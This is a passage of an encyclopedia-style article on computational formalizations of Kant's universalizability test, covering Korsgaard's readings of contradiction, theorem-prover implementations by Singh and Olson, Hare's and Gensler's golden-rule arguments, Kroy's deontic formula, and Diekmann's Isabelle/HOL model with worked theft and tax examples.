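# Computational formalizations of Kant's universalizability test

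## Kant's universalizability test and what a program needs to run it

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that all moral duties rest on one principle, the categorical imperative, which binds rational beings whatever they want. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he gives its first version, the formula of universal law, which tells an agent to act only on a maxim that the agent can "at the same time will" as a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person actually acts on, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I never will". Philosophers call the test based on this formula the universalizability test. The agent imagines everybody acting on the maxim, and may not act on it if that produces a contradiction.

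Kant's test looks for contradictions, a task that seems suited to a computer. It also appeals to people who want machines to reason about morals, because it contains no list of wrong acts. A program could in principle work out that false promises are wrong without anyone having entered that as a rule. The philosopher Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization in 1976. More recently, *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) put a version of the test into proof-checking software, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) built a new logic around it. Whether such systems derive moral verdicts from non-moral premises, or only return the moral assumptions their designers put in, depends on details that Kant left open.

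### From maxim to verdict

Modern accounts usually state the test in four steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* entry takes from Onora O'Neill and John Rawls. First, the agent states the maxim as a personal policy that names an act, the circumstances that call for it and the end it serves: "in circumstances C, I will do A to bring about E". Second, the agent recasts the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts this way by natural necessity. The result is the universalized world. Third, the agent asks whether the maxim is conceivable in that world. Fourth, if it is, the agent asks whether one could rationally will to act on it there. A maxim is permissible only if the answer to both questions is yes.

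If the maxim is not conceivable in its universalized world, there is a contradiction in conception, and the agent has a perfect duty, which in Kant's words "permits no exception to the advantage of inclination". If the world is conceivable but conflicts with something every rational agent must will, there is a contradiction in the will, and the duty is imperfect. An imperfect duty requires the agent to adopt an end but leaves some latitude about when and how much to pursue it. The logical form of a perfect duty is therefore "never (or always) do this in these circumstances", while that of an imperfect duty is "do this sometimes and to some extent".

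Kant illustrates the test with four maxims, which have since become the standard test cases for formal systems:

- A man weary of life resolves, out of self-love, to end it once it threatens more ill than pleasure, and Kant finds a contradiction in conception and so a perfect duty to oneself.
- A man in need of money borrows it on a promise he knows he will not keep, which gives a contradiction in conception and a perfect duty to others.
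- A man in comfortable circumstances lets his talents rust for the sake of amusement, which everyone could do but no rational being can will, so that he has an imperfect duty to himself.
- A man who is doing well refuses to help people in distress, which again everyone could do, but he would be willing away the help he will some day need, and so he has an imperfect duty to others.

Allen Wood argues in a note to the English translation of Kant that universalizability can disqualify particular maxims but cannot establish positive duties, such as keeping one's promises, except in the special case of beneficence. If "lie to get money" fails the test, that maxim is ruled out, but it does not follow that every lie is wrong. A formal system needs an extra step to reach that general rule.

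### What kind of contradiction?

John Stuart Mill thought Kant had shown no contradiction in everyone adopting an immoral rule, only that nobody would choose the consequences. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, takes up this objection and distinguishes three things that "contradiction" might mean.

On the logical reading, universalizing the maxim makes the act impossible. A promise to repay needs somebody who will accept it. If everyone short of money promises falsely, nobody accepts such promises and the practice dies out. We would then have to conceive of a world in which the agent makes such a promise and no such promises exist. Hegel objected, about Kant's similar example of a man who keeps money left in his care, that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. That is true, but Korsgaard replies that the contradiction is between that world and the maxim,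 because the agent proposes to use a practice that the world lacks. A program therefore has to check whether the maxim is consistent with the universal law, not just whether the law is consistent on its own.

The logical reading has trouble with killing. Korsgaard adapts a case from the philosopher Paul Dietrichson in which a mother resolves to kill any child that cries at night more than average, so that she can get enough sleep. Every mother could act on this maxim. Universal abuse can abolish promising because it is a conventional act, which exists only while enough people follow the rules of a practice. Killing is a natural act, which depends only on the laws of nature, so it would remain possible however many people killed. Dietrichson classified such maxims as contradictions in the will. Korsgaard objects that Kant ties contradictions in the will to duties with latitude, and the duty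 not to kill a child has none.

On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if making it a law would leave some instinct or type of act badly suited to its natural purpose. Promising serves to create trust, for example, and it could not do this well if everyone made false promises. This reading can also rule out killing, because the purpose need not come from a convention. In Olson's example, murder conflicts with a natural purpose of happiness. But the agent may not share the purpose. Korsgaard points out that a man bent on suicide does not want his instinct of self-preservation to work, and nothing in his maxim commits him to wanting it. A program using this reading would need a list of natural purposes, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one without also settling moral questions.

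Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the contradiction is that the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose if everybody used it for that purpose. The false promiser would get no money, because nobody would believe him. Korsgaard draws this sense of contradiction from Kant's account of means and ends, in which to will an end is to regard oneself as its cause, and so to will the means. The false promiser contradicts himself because he wills a false promise as a means to money and also wills a world in which it cannot be that means.

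This reading can rule out some natural acts, such as killing. Suppose the runner-up for a job plans to murder the successful candidate and take his place. In the universalized world murder still kills, but the next person who wanted the job would murder the runner-up, who therefore couldn't keep it. Singh argues in the same way about a sleepless mother who kills her loud child. If all mothers did this, her own mother could have killed her. These arguments depend on what one counts as part of the purpose. Korsgaard has to assume that people who want a thing also want to be secure in having it. If the purpose is only "that my rival be dead", the maxim passes. Korsgaard concedes that killing out of revenge or hatred is hard to rule out for this reason, and that the practical reading gives no analysis of suicide.

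Another advantage of the practical reading is that it uses the same sense of contradiction for both tests. In a contradiction in conception, universalizing the maxim thwarts the purpose stated in it. In a contradiction in the will, universalizing the maxim thwarts a purpose that any will has simply by being a will, such as being generally effective in pursuing its ends.

Stapleford (2007) objects in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that the logical reading is more faithful to what Kant wrote. Korsgaard grants that Kant's language supports all three readings and rests her case for the practical reading mainly on philosophical grounds. Singh and Olson both build on the practical reading, so if Stapleford is right, they have formalized Korsgaard's test rather than Kant's. Their choice is understandable because, on this reading, the contradiction is between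 two plain causal claims, that the act brings about the purpose and that it does not.

### The five parts of an implementation

Whichever reading its designer prefers, a program that runs the test needs five things.

1. A format for maxims. Singh uses a triple of circumstances, act and goal. Olson keeps only act and purpose, out of concern that an agent could tailor the circumstances until the maxim passes. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, start from the agent's reasons, which give an action the conditional form of a machine instruction.
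2. An operation that universalizes. In Olson's running example Karli plans a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. The universal law cannot be that everyone deceives Jan. Olson's procedure replaces names with variables, and the law becomes that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
3. Background facts. Pure logic contains no connection between universal lying and disbelief. Singh supplies one as a premise: if everybody utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. Such premises must be non-moral, or the program assumes what it was meant to derive. Korsgaard puts the same constraint on the idea of a rational will, which cannot include an aversion to bad outcomes by definition without making Kant's argument circular.
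4. A consistency checker, which looks for a contradiction among the maxim, its universal law and the background facts.
5. A rule that leads from the contradiction, or from its absence, to a moral verdict.

The verdict is usually a formula of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the standard scheme, which takes "it is obligatory that" as basic and defines the rest from it. Something is impermissible if its negation is obligatory, and permissible if its negation is not obligatory. A common way to give these terms exact truth conditions is to say that p is obligatory in our world if p holds in every possible world acceptable from the standpoint of ours. Our own world need not be among the acceptable ones, so people can violate obligations, and "p is obligatory" does not imply p.

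A deontic logic specifies how obligation, permission and prohibition relate to one another. It does not by itself contain Kant's test, so someone still has to say which maxims belong in each category. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Thomas Powers described a machine that would classify acts as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency, perhaps with the help of additional "buttressing" rules.

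For the consistency check, a designer can use a theorem prover, software that checks proofs and searches for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* entry, a search ends when the program finds a proof, detects that there is none, or runs out of resources. A countermodel, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, shows that there is no proof. For example, the argument "Nobody believes a liar; nobody believes Jan; therefore Jan is a liar" has a countermodel in which Jan is the only person, is honest, and is believed by nobody. Singh uses the prover Isabelle together with Nitpick, a tool that searches for countermodels. Nitpick found one for the formula of universal law in the deontic logic Singh started from, which confirmed that the formula had to be added as an axiom.

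### Proving a prohibition and proving a permission

Write Γ for the background facts, M for the agent's willing of the maxim and U(M) for the agent's willing of its universal law. The test then asks whether

Γ, M, U(M) ⊢ ⊥

that is, whether a contradiction (⊥) is derivable (⊢) from the three together. To establish a prohibition, one proof is enough. To establish a permission, one has to show that none of the infinitely many possible proofs ends in a contradiction.

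Finding a contradiction and confirming that there is none are different computational tasks. Kurt Gödel showed that in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" applied to individuals, whatever follows from a set of premises has a finite proof. A program that works through all proofs in order will therefore eventually find a contradiction if there is one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can both find every contradiction and, in every other case, correctly report that there is none. If a search has found nothing after a week, the maxim may be free of contradiction, or the program may not have reached the proof yet.

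A model finder can sometimes prove that Γ, M and U(M) are consistent by finding a finite model in which all three are true. But some consistent premises have no finite model. For example, if "later than" is transitive and no loan is later than itself, "for every loan there is a later loan" requires infinitely many loans. A designer can guarantee an answer by restricting the language, for instance to a fixed finite set of people and acts, so that the program can try every case. In a richer language, such as the higher-order logic of Isabelle/HOL, statements can also quantify over properties. No proof system for higher-order logic captures everything that follows on the standard interpretation, so even a search for contradictions is not guaranteed to find one that exists.

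The rule from contradiction to verdict therefore has to cover searches that end in neither a proof nor a model. Olson makes a maxim permissible if and only if no contradiction is derivable, and adds the default that what one cannot prove permissible is not permissible. This default is harmless in theory, but in a program with a time limit it would turn every inconclusive search into a prohibition, even when the maxim is harmless. The opposite default would permit wrong maxims whose contradictions take too long to find. Singh's axiom is a one-way implication from failure to universalize to prohibition, which is closer to Wood's view that the test can only rule maxims out.

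Another difficulty, besides time, is that the program's verdicts depend on which background facts its designer includes. A program with no background facts will permit the false promise, because nothing in it links universal lying to disbelief. In ordinary logic, adding a premise can create a contradiction but never remove one, so a model that shows a maxim to be consistent does so only relative to the facts listed, and an omitted fact could still produce a contradiction. Inconsistent background facts cause false prohibitions. Anything follows from contradictory premises, so a single clash among the facts would condemn every maxim, including helping the poor. A proof that a maxim is wrong therefore needs to be accompanied by a model in which the background facts and the maxim are true together without the universal law.

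## Judging others as one judges oneself: Hare, Gensler and Kroy

Kant's test needs background facts because its result depends on what would happen if everyone acted on a maxim. Philosophers also use the word "universalizability" for two requirements that don't involve imagining this and are easier to put into logic. One is impartiality, which requires the same moral judgment about relevantly similar cases. If Karli thinks she may deceive Jan to get a loan, she must think that anyone in her situation may do the same, even to her. The other is the golden rule, which requires people to treat others only as they are willing to be treated in the same situation. Karli violates it if she deceives Jan but is unwilling for anyone to deceive her in Jan's situation.

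The encyclopedia article *Moral universalizability* separates such requirements into universal applicability and universal practice. The two differ in where the word "everyone" stands. Let M(x) mean that x acts on principle M, and let C(p) mean that p meets some moral standard:

- Universal applicability: ∀x C(M(x)). Each person's acting on M meets the standard, taking one person at a time.
- Universal practice: C(∀x M(x)). Everybody's acting on M together meets the standard.

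Impartiality and the golden rule concern universal applicability, while Kant's universalized world is a case of universal practice. The two can differ, as in a race, where any runner can come first but not all of them can. According to the article, Mill rejected universal practice as part of any fundamental moral principle. He still thought that considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way was a useful guide to whether a single act was likely to do good.

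### Hare's argument from the meaning of "ought"

The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) tried to derive the golden rule from impartiality by analysing the meaning of moral words. He called his view universal prescriptivism and developed it in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963). On this view, a judgment about what someone ought to do has two logical properties. It is universalizable, so it commits the speaker to the same judgment about every case with the same features, described without naming any individual. It is also prescriptive, meaning that anyone who sincerely accepts "I ought to do this" thereby accepts the command "let me do this".

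Hare's main example in *Freedom and Reason* is a chain of debts. Suppose Ann owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. Ben would like to imprison Ann, and wonders whether he can say that he ought to. The argument goes as follows:

1. Ben judges that he ought to imprison Ann because she has not paid him.
2. By universalizability, he must judge that every creditor in such a situation ought to imprison the debtor.
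3. Ben has not paid Carl, and their situation is otherwise the same.
4. Ben must therefore judge that Carl ought to imprison him.
5. By prescriptivity, he must accept "let Carl imprison me".
6. Ben does not want to go to prison, and does not accept this.

Ben therefore has to give up the judgment he started with. The argument takes universalizability and prescriptivity from Hare's theory of "ought", and adds the fact that Ben is in debt to Carl and Ben's desire not to go to prison. It does not need the debt, because a judgment about all such cases covers hypothetical ones. If Ben owed nobody anything, he would still have to imagine being in Ann's place, with her wants, and consider whether he accepts imprisonment there.

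Hare's conclusion is only that Ben cannot consistently say he ought to imprison Ann, which is weaker than "Ben ought not to imprison Ann". If Ben says instead that he may imprison her, Hare can repeat the argument, since Ben would then have to accept that Carl may imprison him. But Ben can escape the argument by imprisoning Ann without making any moral judgment.

Ben might also care so much about the sanctity of debts that he wants Carl to lock him up too. His attitudes are then consistent, and he can keep his judgment. Hare called people like this fanatics. His most extreme example is a Nazi who thinks that all Jews should be killed, and who still thinks so after learning that he is Jewish himself. In 1963 Hare conceded that logic could not refute a sincere fanatic, and relied on the assumption that few people would stay fanatical once they had really imagined the victim's position.

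In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to improve the argument by claiming that someone who fully grasps what a victim prefers will acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to himself in that victim's place. The Nazi would then have to weigh his ideal against the preferences of everyone it would kill, and those preferences would almost certainly outweigh it. This turns the argument into a form of utilitarianism, and it depends on a disputed claim about how imagining someone else's preference affects one's own. A program built on the 1963 version would not have to weigh preferences, but it would need a record of what the agent is willing to undergo, and it would not reject the fanatic's judgment.

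### Gensler's golden rule as a theorem

Gensler's *Formal Ethics* (1996) was inspired by both Kant and Hare, but Harry Gensler, an American logician, did not want his results to depend on a theory of what "ought" means. He treated the principles as norms of consistency, comparable to the norm against believing a contradiction. He meant them to be common ground between moral theories and not a complete theory. The system has four axioms:

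- Rationality: be consistent.
- Ends and means: if you have an end, take the means you believe necessary to it.
- Prescriptivity: keep your actions and your will in line with your moral beliefs.
- Universalizability: make similar evaluations of similar cases.

The universalizability axiom can be written, in notation close to Gensler's, as

R(a) → ∃F (F(a) ∧ ■∀b (F(b) → R(b)))

Here R means "is all right", and ■ means "in every actual or hypothetical case". If act a is all right, then it has some property F such that every act with F, real or imagined, is all right. F may be very complex, but its description may not contain proper names. The axiom does not specify F, which could even be the complete description of the act, in which case no two real acts would share it. The axiom still has consequences because it covers hypothetical cases, and one can always imagine an exact copy of a situation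 with the people in it exchanged.

Gensler derives the golden rule from universalizability and prescriptivity. Suppose you are consistent and you do something to another person.

1. By prescriptivity, you believe that it is all right for you to do it.
2. By universalizability, you believe that it would be all right for someone to do it to you in the same situation.
3. By prescriptivity again, you are willing that someone do it to you in that situation.

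A consistent person therefore never does something to another while being unwilling that anyone do it to them in the same situation. The first step counts acting without any moral belief about one's act as inconsistent, which rules out a way to avoid the argument that Hare had left open. Someone who thinks a person can consistently have no moral beliefs will reject the theorem at this step.

In the wording that jorndoe (2022) quotes in the forum post *Gensler's Golden Rule*, the rule tells people not to combine two things, doing something to another and being unwilling to have it done to oneself in the same situation. Write D for the deed, U for the unwillingness and O for "it ought to be that". The theorem has the form

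O¬(D ∧ U)

and not the form

U → O¬D

The difference matters because people's attitudes can be mistaken. For example, a doctor with a phobia of needles may be unwilling that anyone ever give her an injection. Under the conditional form, U → O¬D, she would have a duty not to inject her patients. Under Gensler's form, she has an inconsistency, which she can remove by changing her attitude to injections. The rule doesn't determine whether she should change her attitude or stop injecting patients. She needs other reasons to decide, such as the fact that the injections save lives.

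The rule does not make an act permissible just because the agent is willing to have it done to her, either. Gensler imagines a woman, Electra, who wrongly believes that electric shocks are pleasant. She gives other people shocks and is willing to receive them. Her attitudes are consistent with her acts, but what she does is still wrong. Gensler therefore advises people using the rule to find out how an act affects others and imagine having it done to themselves before they test for consistency.

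### How this version avoids the absurdities of the literal rule

Scholars often dismiss the golden rule as a proverb that leads to absurdities when stated clearly. Gensler sets out to answer this charge in *Ethics and the Golden Rule*. Read literally, the rule is "if you want others to do something to you, do it to them". A patient who wants a surgeon to take out his appendix would then have to take out the surgeon's. Adding the clause "in the same situation" blocks this, because the surgeon is healthy and the patient is not willing to lose a healthy appendix. The situation also includes the other person's tastes, so someone who enjoys loud music at midnight has to imagine hearing it as a neighbour who hates it.

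A different problem arises when the person being acted on has bad judgment. A toddler screams when a parent pulls them away from an electrical socket, and the parent would have screamed too at that age. But Gensler's rule concerns the parent's present attitude to the imagined case, and the parent is now entirely willing for someone to have pulled them away as a toddler.

The same point answers one of Kant's objections to the everyday rule "do not do to others what you do not want done to you". In a footnote to the *Groundwork*, he refused to treat the rule as a basic principle, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge. With Gensler's wording, the judge can reply that she is willing now for another judge to sentence her in the imagined case where she committed the crime.

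Kant's other complaints are harder to answer. He noted that many people would happily go without help from others if this excused them from giving any. Such people satisfy Gensler's rule as easily as the fanatic satisfies Hare's argument. Kant also pointed out that the everyday rule contains no duties to oneself. Gensler covers some of these with a broader principle: act only as you are willing for anyone to act in the same situation, whatever the time and whoever the person. A man who drinks all night then has to imagine himself the next morning and consider whether he is willing that he should have done so. Gensler calls this principle the "formula of universal law", but it differs from the test Kant described because it involves changing places with one person at a time, including one's later self, and never involves everybody acting on the maxim at once.

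### Kroy's formula

Moshe Kroy's 1976 paper is explicitly about Kant. According to Olson, it gives partial formalizations of the first two versions of the categorical imperative, using the possible-world semantics of the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In semantics of this kind an act is permissible if it happens in at least one acceptable world. Singh states the centre of Kroy's formalization as the principle that an act permissible for someone is permissible for everyone. With P for "it is permissible that" and A(x) for "x does A", this becomes

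∃x P A(x) → ∀x P A(x)

The formula has a counterpart for obligation. If it holds for every act and omission, one can put "does not do A" in place of "does A" and reverse the conditional, which gives

∃x O A(x) → ∀x O A(x)

so that what is obligatory for one person is obligatory for all.

Deontic logic alone does not guarantee any of this. Suppose there is a single acceptable world, in which Karli takes the car and Jan does not. Taking the car is then permissible for Karli but not for Jan. In *Introduction to Logic*, Gensler (2017) marks a closely related inference as invalid, from "it is permissible that someone do A" to "each person may do A". Kroy's principle therefore adds to the logic by ruling out double standards.

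Kroy's principle cannot condemn an act without an added moral premise. Suppose every possible world is acceptable. Then everyone may do anything that is possible, including murder, and the formula is true because nobody has a permission that others lack. If the acceptable worlds are instead exactly those that contain no murder, then murder is forbidden to everyone, and the formula is again true as far as murder is concerned. The principle gives no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. If a designer adds the premise that Jan may not murder, a program can derive that Karli may not either, but the designer has then supplied the moral verdict. This is why Kroy's version can prohibit neither conventional nor natural acts in Singh's comparison, where it passes two of eight tests.

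Kroy's formula also leaves out the universalized world. "Permissible for everyone", ∀x P A(x), requires an acceptable world for each person's act, but these can be different worlds. Kant's test concerns one world in which they all act. A formula closer to it would be

∃x P A(x) → P ∀x A(x)

on which an act is permissible for one person only if it is permissible for all of them to do it together. Given the non-moral premise that not everyone can do A, this formula does yield a prohibition, because no world, acceptable or otherwise, then contains everybody's doing A. It is also far too strict, since it would forbid anyone to win a race.

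Kroy's principle also needs a restriction on what counts as an act. Let A(x) be "x is Karli and x goes for a walk". If Karli may go for a walk, A is permissible for her, so the formula makes A permissible for Jan. But Jan is not Karli in any possible world, so A cannot be permissible for Jan. Without a ban on names in the description of the act, the formula would therefore contradict any permission Karli has. Gensler's axiom includes this ban. The description also has to include the relevant circumstances, or a surgeon's permission to cut people open would extend to everyone. Neither Kroy's formula nor Gensler's axiom provides a way to decide which circumstances are relevant.

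Olson describes Kroy's result as a trivial form of the golden rule. That seems too generous, at least for the principle as Singh states it. The principle has no term for what anyone wants or is willing to undergo, so it expresses only impartiality. One would have to add something like Gensler's prescriptivity to get the golden rule from it.

### One false promise, three results

If Karli makes Jan a false promise, impartiality requires her to judge everyone in her position as she judges herself. If she thinks her promise is permissible, she must think that anyone short of money may make a false promise, including to her. She can accept this and still make the promise. Using Kroy's formula, a program that starts from "Karli may do this" will derive that Jan and everyone else may do it too. It will reach a contradiction only if someone has added the premise that the act is forbidden to somebody.

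The golden rule tests Karli's plan against her attitude to being deceived. If she is unwilling to be cheated in Jan's situation, she cannot consistently go through with the plan. Most people would fail this test. But suppose Karli believes that lenders should look after themselves, and that she would deserve to lose her money if she were as trusting as Jan. Her attitudes are then consistent, and neither Gensler's theorem nor Hare's argument gives her a reason to stop.

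Kant's test also condemns this hardened Karli. Olson stresses that "can will" in Kant's formula does not mean "would want", so her readiness to be cheated is irrelevant. Her promise could not get her the money if everyone short of money made the same promise, and changing how she feels about being deceived does not remove that contradiction.

The result depends on how lenders behave, however. If the state repaid every lender whose borrower defaulted, lenders would hand over money whether or not they believed the promise. Universal false promising would then not stop Karli from getting her loan, so the contradiction would disappear on the practical reading. Karli would still violate the golden rule if she hated being deceived. The two tests also differ on killing out of revenge. The practical reading struggles to condemn it, but Gensler's theorem forbids the combination of killing someone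 and being unwilling to be killed in the victim's place.

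## Judging maxims by their results: Diekmann's categorical imperative in Isabelle

*Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie* (Diekmann 2023) is a German-language introduction to the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL that uses moral philosophy as its example. Its version of the categorical imperative compares people's situations before and after an action, such as what a borrower and a lender each own before and after a loan. These comparisons are easier to make than checking what the borrower intended. Diekmann calls this version a personal interpretation that partly contradicts Kant. Its main inspiration is Bertrand Russell, who thought that Kant's principle gives a necessary but not a sufficient criterion of virtue, and that a sufficient one would have to consider the effects of actions.

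The interpretation is extensional, meaning it treats two things as the same if they have the same outward properties, even if their descriptions differ. For example, {0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10} and "the even numbers from 0 to 10" are extensionally the same set because they have the same members. The descriptions differ intensionally because one is a list and the other is a rule.

Diekmann treats acts in the same way. The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* quotes Kant's example of a shopkeeper who does not overcharge an inexperienced customer. The shopkeeper may be honest out of duty or self-interest. The same goods and money change hands either way, so the two cases are a single act in an extensional model.

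### People, worlds, plans and standards

The model has five types of object:

- A person is any member of the population, which in the examples consists of Alice, Bob, Carol and Eve.
- A world is whatever state of affairs the designer wants to track. In most of the examples it gives each person a whole number for their possessions, with negative numbers for debts.
- An act is a pair of worlds, one before and one after.
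- A plan (*Handlungsabsicht*) is a function that takes a person and a world and returns the world that results if that person carries out the plan. It can also return nothing, which means that the attempt fails.
- A maxim is a function that takes a person and an act and returns "true" if the act is all right from that person's point of view.

Diekmann's "maxim" is a standard for judging acts, such as "I lose nothing". "Standard" is a better word for it, because a maxim in Kant's sense contains something the agent proposes to do, and this does not. The plan is closer to Kant's maxim because it contains an act and can contain circumstances, but it does not include a purpose.

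A plan must be well formed, which means that it may not single people out by name. The test for this is to exchange two people. Let h(p, w) be the world that results when p carries out plan h in world w, and let s exchange Alice's and Bob's possessions. Then h has to satisfy

h(Alice, w) = s(h(Bob, s(w)))

and the same for every other pair. In words, Alice's carrying out the plan has the same result as exchanging her possessions with Bob's, having Bob carry it out, and exchanging them back. Diekmann took the idea from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

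"Steal 5 from Bob" fails this test. "Steal 5 from the first person on the list who owns 10" also fails, although it contains no name. If Alice and Bob both own 10 and Alice comes first on the list, Bob would take 5 from Alice, but Alice would try to steal from herself and change nothing. Under Diekmann's repaired plan, a person steals only if exactly one person owns 10. This plan is well formed, but nobody can steal when there are two possible victims.

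### The definition in symbols

Fix a world. Let a(q, h) be the act in which person q carries out plan h there, and let m(p, a) mean that act a is all right by standard m from p's point of view. W(h) means that h is well formed, and E(i, h) that i's attempt at h would not fail. Standard m then satisfies the categorical imperative in that world if

∀h ( W(h) → ( ∃i ( E(i, h) ∧ m(i, a(i, h)) ) → ∀p ∀q m(p, a(q, h)) ) )

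The parts translate as follows:

- ∀h ( W(h) → … ): for every well-formed plan h,
- ∃i ( E(i, h) ∧ m(i, a(i, h)) ) → … : if there is somebody who can carry out h and whose doing so is all right from their own point of view,
- ∀p ∀q m(p, a(q, h)): then anybody's carrying out h is all right from everybody's point of view.

With four people, the last line covers sixteen combinations of agent and judge. Diekmann regards it as a version of the golden rule.

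The definition sorts plans into allowed, forbidden and undecided. A standard allows a plan if the last line is true. It forbids the plan if the last line is false and nobody who can carry it out could approve of doing so. If the last line is false but somebody who can carry out the plan could approve of doing so, the plan is undecided, and the standard fails the categorical imperative.

Diekmann adds only definitions to Isabelle/HOL and no axioms, so the model cannot introduce a contradiction from which everything could be proved forbidden. Singh adds the formula of universal law as an axiom, and found that the axiom is inconsistent unless it is limited to well-formed maxims.

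### A theft in numbers

Suppose Alice owns 5, Bob owns 10, Carol owes 3 and Eve has nothing. The plan is to steal 5 from the person who owns 10, and the standard is "I lose nothing". If Alice carries out the plan, she ends up with 10 and Bob with 5. The result meets the standard from Alice's point of view but not from Bob's, so the theft is undecided and the standard fails.

If the standard changes to "nobody loses anything", Alice can no longer approve of her theft, because Bob loses 5. The same goes for Carol and Eve. Bob cannot carry out the plan, since he would be stealing from himself. Nobody who can carry out the theft can approve of it, so the standard forbids it.

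Bob's failed attempt leaves everyone with what they had, which is acceptable by the standard. Without the condition E(i, h), Bob would count as someone who can approve of the theft, and "nobody loses anything" would fail the categorical imperative. Diekmann finds the condition a little clumsy but keeps it to exclude such cases.

Diekmann applied five standards to five plans in this world. The plans are the theft, creating 5 for oneself out of nothing, resetting everyone to 0, wrecking everything (which leaves everyone with one less than the poorest person had), and an impossible plan that always fails.

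| Standard | Create | Steal | Reset | Wreck | Impossible plan | Passes on these plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lose nothing | allowed | undecided | undecided | forbidden | allowed | no |
| Nobody loses anything | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | yes |
| I gain something | undecided | undecided | undecided | forbidden | forbidden | no |
| The total rises | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | yes |
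| The total does not fall | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | yes |

Some of these results are odd. The maxim "I gain something" cannot allow Alice to create wealth, because Bob gains nothing when she does. The maxim "the total rises" forbids the impossible plan, but Diekmann objects that it also forbids inaction in general.

The most important result is in the "Steal" column. The standard "nobody loses anything" forbids theft and "the total does not fall" allows it, yet both pass, so the categorical imperative gives no reason to prefer the first. "Stealing is bad" therefore follows only once the designer has chosen a standard that forbids theft, although Diekmann presents it as following from a very general formalization.

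Two trivial standards also pass. "Everything is all right" passes and allows every plan, which would suit the hardened Karli, who has no objection to being cheated herself. "Nothing is all right" passes vacuously because nobody can approve of their own act, so the "if" part of the definition is never true. It forbids every plan, including doing nothing.

### A plan that no sensible standard can judge

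The "yes" entries in the table cover only five plans, while the full definition covers every well-formed plan. Diekmann knows of no non-trivial standard that passes for all of them, and shows why with a plan based on the Collatz problem in arithmetic: if you own an even number, halve it, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Alice would go from 5 to 16 without anyone losing anything, but Bob would drop from 10 to 5. The standard "nobody loses anything" therefore allows Alice's act but not Bob's, so even this standard fails.

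Diekmann proves that "nobody loses anything" passes in every world if we consider only plans whose verdict stays the same when any two people swap possessions. This restriction excludes the Collatz plan.

Another repair is to divide the plan. Diekmann tries this on a more drastic example, in which people who own an odd number create 5 for themselves and people who own an even number wreck everything. The single plan is undecided. When Diekmann splits it into two plans, each of which fails for the people it does not apply to, "nobody loses anything" allows the creating and forbids the wrecking. This turns part of the plan into a circumstance, so the designer still has to decide which circumstances belong in a plan, as with Kroy's formula and Gensler's axiom.

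### Gifts, mining and taxes

In the number world, giving somebody 5 is the same as stealing −5 from them, so under "I lose nothing" a gift is as immoral as a theft. To tell the two apart, Diekmann gives each person a list of the agreements they accept. Suppose Alice and Bob both accept that 3 should pass from Bob to Alice. Carrying out the agreement leaves Alice with 8 and Bob with 7, and removes the agreement from both lists. A theft of 3 has the same effect on their possessions but leaves the lists unchanged.

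The model is still extensional, because consent is now part of the world. Diekmann then widens the standard to "nobody loses anything, or everyone affected has agreed", which still forbids theft but allows people to carry out agreements and to mine 5 from an environment worth 600. Diekmann also adds a requirement that the environment must not shrink, which forbids mining. Both changes give sensible verdicts, but Diekmann made each by adding a moral premise after noticing a verdict that seemed wrong or incomplete.

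The tax example has the same weakness. Its standard is that everyone who earns at least as much as I do must pay at least as much tax and have at least as much left after tax. Alice earns 8, Bob 3 and Eve 5. The plan "I pay 1" fails because, if only Bob pays, Alice earns more than he does but pays less. The plans "everyone pays 1" and "nobody pays" both pass.

The standard already compares each person's tax with what higher earners pay, though Diekmann is excited that a principle of equal treatment emerges from it unrequested. Diekmann also proves a theorem about taxes that never exceed a person's income and exempt incomes up to 9,888 euros. Such a tax meets the standard in every world if and only if higher earners never pay less or keep less than lower earners. A simplified German income tax meets the standard, taking nothing from an income of 10,000 euros, 511 from 14,000 and 1,857 from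 20,000. The theorem is a useful check that the standard means what Diekmann intended, but it gives no independent reason to think such taxes are fair.

### Kant's test or impartiality?

Like Kroy's principle, Diekmann's definition goes from what is all right for somebody to what is all right for everybody. It is stronger because it includes the point of view of the people affected, so Bob's loss can count against Alice. But it treats each person's act separately, always starting from the same world. Nobody acts in a world that the others have already changed, so the definition contains no universalized world.

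Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, model how people answer the question "what if everybody did that?" Their model compares the outcome if nobody does something with the outcome if everyone who wants to do it does. Suppose a fishery can survive seven people using a powerful new hook. On this model, using the hook is acceptable if three people want to, but wrong for each of them if ten do. Diekmann's test, by contrast, considers each of the ten using the hook alone, which catches that person more fish and leaves the others no worse off. The criterion "nobody loses anything" therefore allows the hook however many people want to use it.

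Levine and colleagues compare how good the outcomes are, which is also different from looking for a contradiction. Kant's test on the practical reading needs everyone to act, and it also needs a purpose. Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Eve carry out the plan of stealing 5 from whoever owns 10, one after another:

1. Alice steals from Bob, which leaves her with 10 and him with 5.
2. Bob steals from Alice, which leaves him with 10 and her with 5.
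3. Carol steals from Bob, which leaves her with 2 and him with 5.
4. Eve finds nobody who owns 10, and her attempt fails.

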